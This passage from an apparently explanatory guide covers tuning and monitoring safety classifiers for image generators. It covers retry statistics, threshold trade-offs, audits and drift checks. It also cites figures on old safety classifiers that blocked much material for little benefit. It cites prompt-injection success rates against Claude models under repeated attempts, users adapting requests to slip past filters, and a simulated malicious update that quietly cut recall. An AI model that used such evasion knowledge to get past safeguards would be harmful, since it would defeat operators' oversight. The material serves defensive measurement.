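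Published figures for *prompt injection*, a different kind of attack, fit this pattern. The attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100. For the later Claude Opus 4.6 in one setting, VentureBeat reports 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded by then. Retrying still raised the success rate greatly in both cases.

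By contrast, a user who learns from each refusal and changes the request could succeed more often than the calculation predicts, because it assumes that attempts are independent.

An operator can measure the effect of retries directly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses an estimator from earlier work by Chen and others. The operator runs each test request n times and counts the c runs in which a prohibited output gets through. The estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is

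1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A request that gets through once in 20 runs has an estimated 50% chance of getting through at least once in ten. The operator then averages over all requests. Suppose it runs 100 requests 20 times each and finds 78 misses, a rate of 3.9%. If all 78 came from just four requests, the average chance over ten attempts would be about 4%, not 33%. This covers only repeats of the same request. To measure learning, the operator needs testers who can see the filter's decisions and respond to them.

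### The cost of lowering the threshold

Lowering the threshold can offset adaptation, but the harm falls mostly on honest users. Suppose users learn to reduce the scores of forged pictures by 0.05. With the error rates from the police test, recall at a threshold of 0.85 would drop from 97.4% to 91.9%. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would restore it. If 1% of images are prohibited, the lower threshold would catch 550 more prohibited images per million images checked. It would also add 24,750 false blocks, or 45 for each extra catch, because honest users' pictures score the same as before. If users then reduced their scores by another 0.05, recall would fall back to 91.9%, and the extra false blocks would remain.

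*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of this trade-off. It defines *social burden* as the average effort or expense that people who deserve a favourable decision need to get one. For a broad class of cost functions, any threshold that is more accurate against gaming than the institution's ordinary threshold also increases this burden. At the school that now asks for 150 books, an honest family with 120 has to buy 30 more. For a likeness filter, the burden is the time users spend redrawing characters they never meant to resemble a real person.

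The burden can also fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and Milli and colleagues show that this gap widens as the institution tightens its rule. They recommend a threshold between the one that ignores gaming and the one that counters it best. Their proof assumes that people respond perfectly to the classifier, which they acknowledge is unlikely.

Checking a sample of suspicious cases is an alternative. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model a lender that can audit applicants as well as score them. One applicant can fake an asset figure at a cost of 0.2 or earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, and would lose 2 if caught faking. With a 5% chance of detection, faking costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes. With a 40% chance, it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential even though the lender hasn't made its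 score stricter.

A filter's operator could similarly review a sample of images that score just below the threshold and suspend accounts that repeatedly produce clear violations. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for continuing biological misuse of Images 2.0, and suspends some of the accounts involved. But audits also lead to some false accusations. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, the best level of auditing is the lowest one that deters gaming. They also find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, whereas a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties and more checks. Penalties are especially hard to justify for borderline likenesses, since a user could lose an account over a resemblance that half the reviewers don't see.

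A better classifier can sometimes avoid the trade-off. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports Anthropic's claim that its revised safety classifiers would trigger 85% less often. On one benchmark, the share of tasks that triggered them fell from 42% to 5%, while measures of resistance to attack changed little. If those measures are representative, the old classifiers were blocking a lot of material without much benefit.

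Lowering the threshold makes sense as a temporary measure when misses are very harmful and the operator has measured how many more violating images the lower threshold would catch. In the long term, it works less well than limiting retries, auditing accounts or retraining the classifier on the images it missed.

### A monitoring routine

To notice drift, an operator has to keep repeating the random audit described earlier, on both blocked and released images. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) checks its automated labels in a similar way. Its researchers reviewed 100 random outputs by hand, and they recommend a second audit with extra cases near the boundary that affects the failure rate most. An invented week shows how much the weighting matters:

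| Images | Total | Labelled | Found prohibited | Each stands for | Estimated prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 12,000 | 400 | 320 | 30 | 9,600 |
| Released, just below the threshold | 20,000 | 400 | 40 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Released, all others | 968,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 484 | 484 |

Recall is 9,600 out of 12,084, or 79%. Without the weights, it would appear to be 320 out of 361, or 89%. The false positive rate is about 0.24%, but the unweighted figure would be 3.3%.

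The recall estimate is still rough because a single image in the last row stands for 484 misses. A 95% interval for that row alone runs from about 12 to 2,700 misses, which would put recall between 67% and 83%. A fall from 79% to 74% the following week would therefore give an operator little reason to change anything. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A weekly test at the 5% significance level would give two or three a year even if nothing had changed.

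A few fixed sets of material help to identify the cause of a real change:

- If stored images get new scores, the classifier has changed.
- If stored prompts produce images with different scores from a new generator, the generator has changed.
- If reviewers give old images different labels, the policy or its interpretation has changed.
- If images start to accumulate just below the threshold, users are probably adapting.

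The operator should track errors separately for demographic groups, types of content and heavily targeted people. Shire and Kim simulated a malicious update that lowered scores for one category of harm. In three of five attempts on one category, the update reduced recall for that category by at least 10 percentage points without triggering their checks on AUC or the estimated false positive rate. Testing on a small held-out set of labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed all three. They designed this check after seeing the attack, so it may work less well against an attacker who expects it.

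When the errors really have changed, the operator should choose a new threshold on fresh labelled data, using the calibration methods described earlier, and confirm it on images not used to choose it. If only the base rate has changed, correcting the scores for it may be enough. If users have adapted, the old labelled images are of little use, because they show what people made before they knew where the threshold was.

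Each threshold change needs a dated record of the old and new thresholds, the versions of the classifier, generator, policy and protected list, the error rates with their uncertainty, and the reason for the decision. Without it, later comparisons can mislead. In April 2026, OpenAI wrote that since launching 4o image generation it had given its safety model new training, improved its policies and switched its evaluations from matching categories to judging the real risk of harm. A difference between its 2025 and 2026 error rates therefore can't be attributed to the filter alone. An operator can separate these effects by running the old and new versions on the same labelled images and changing one component at a time.
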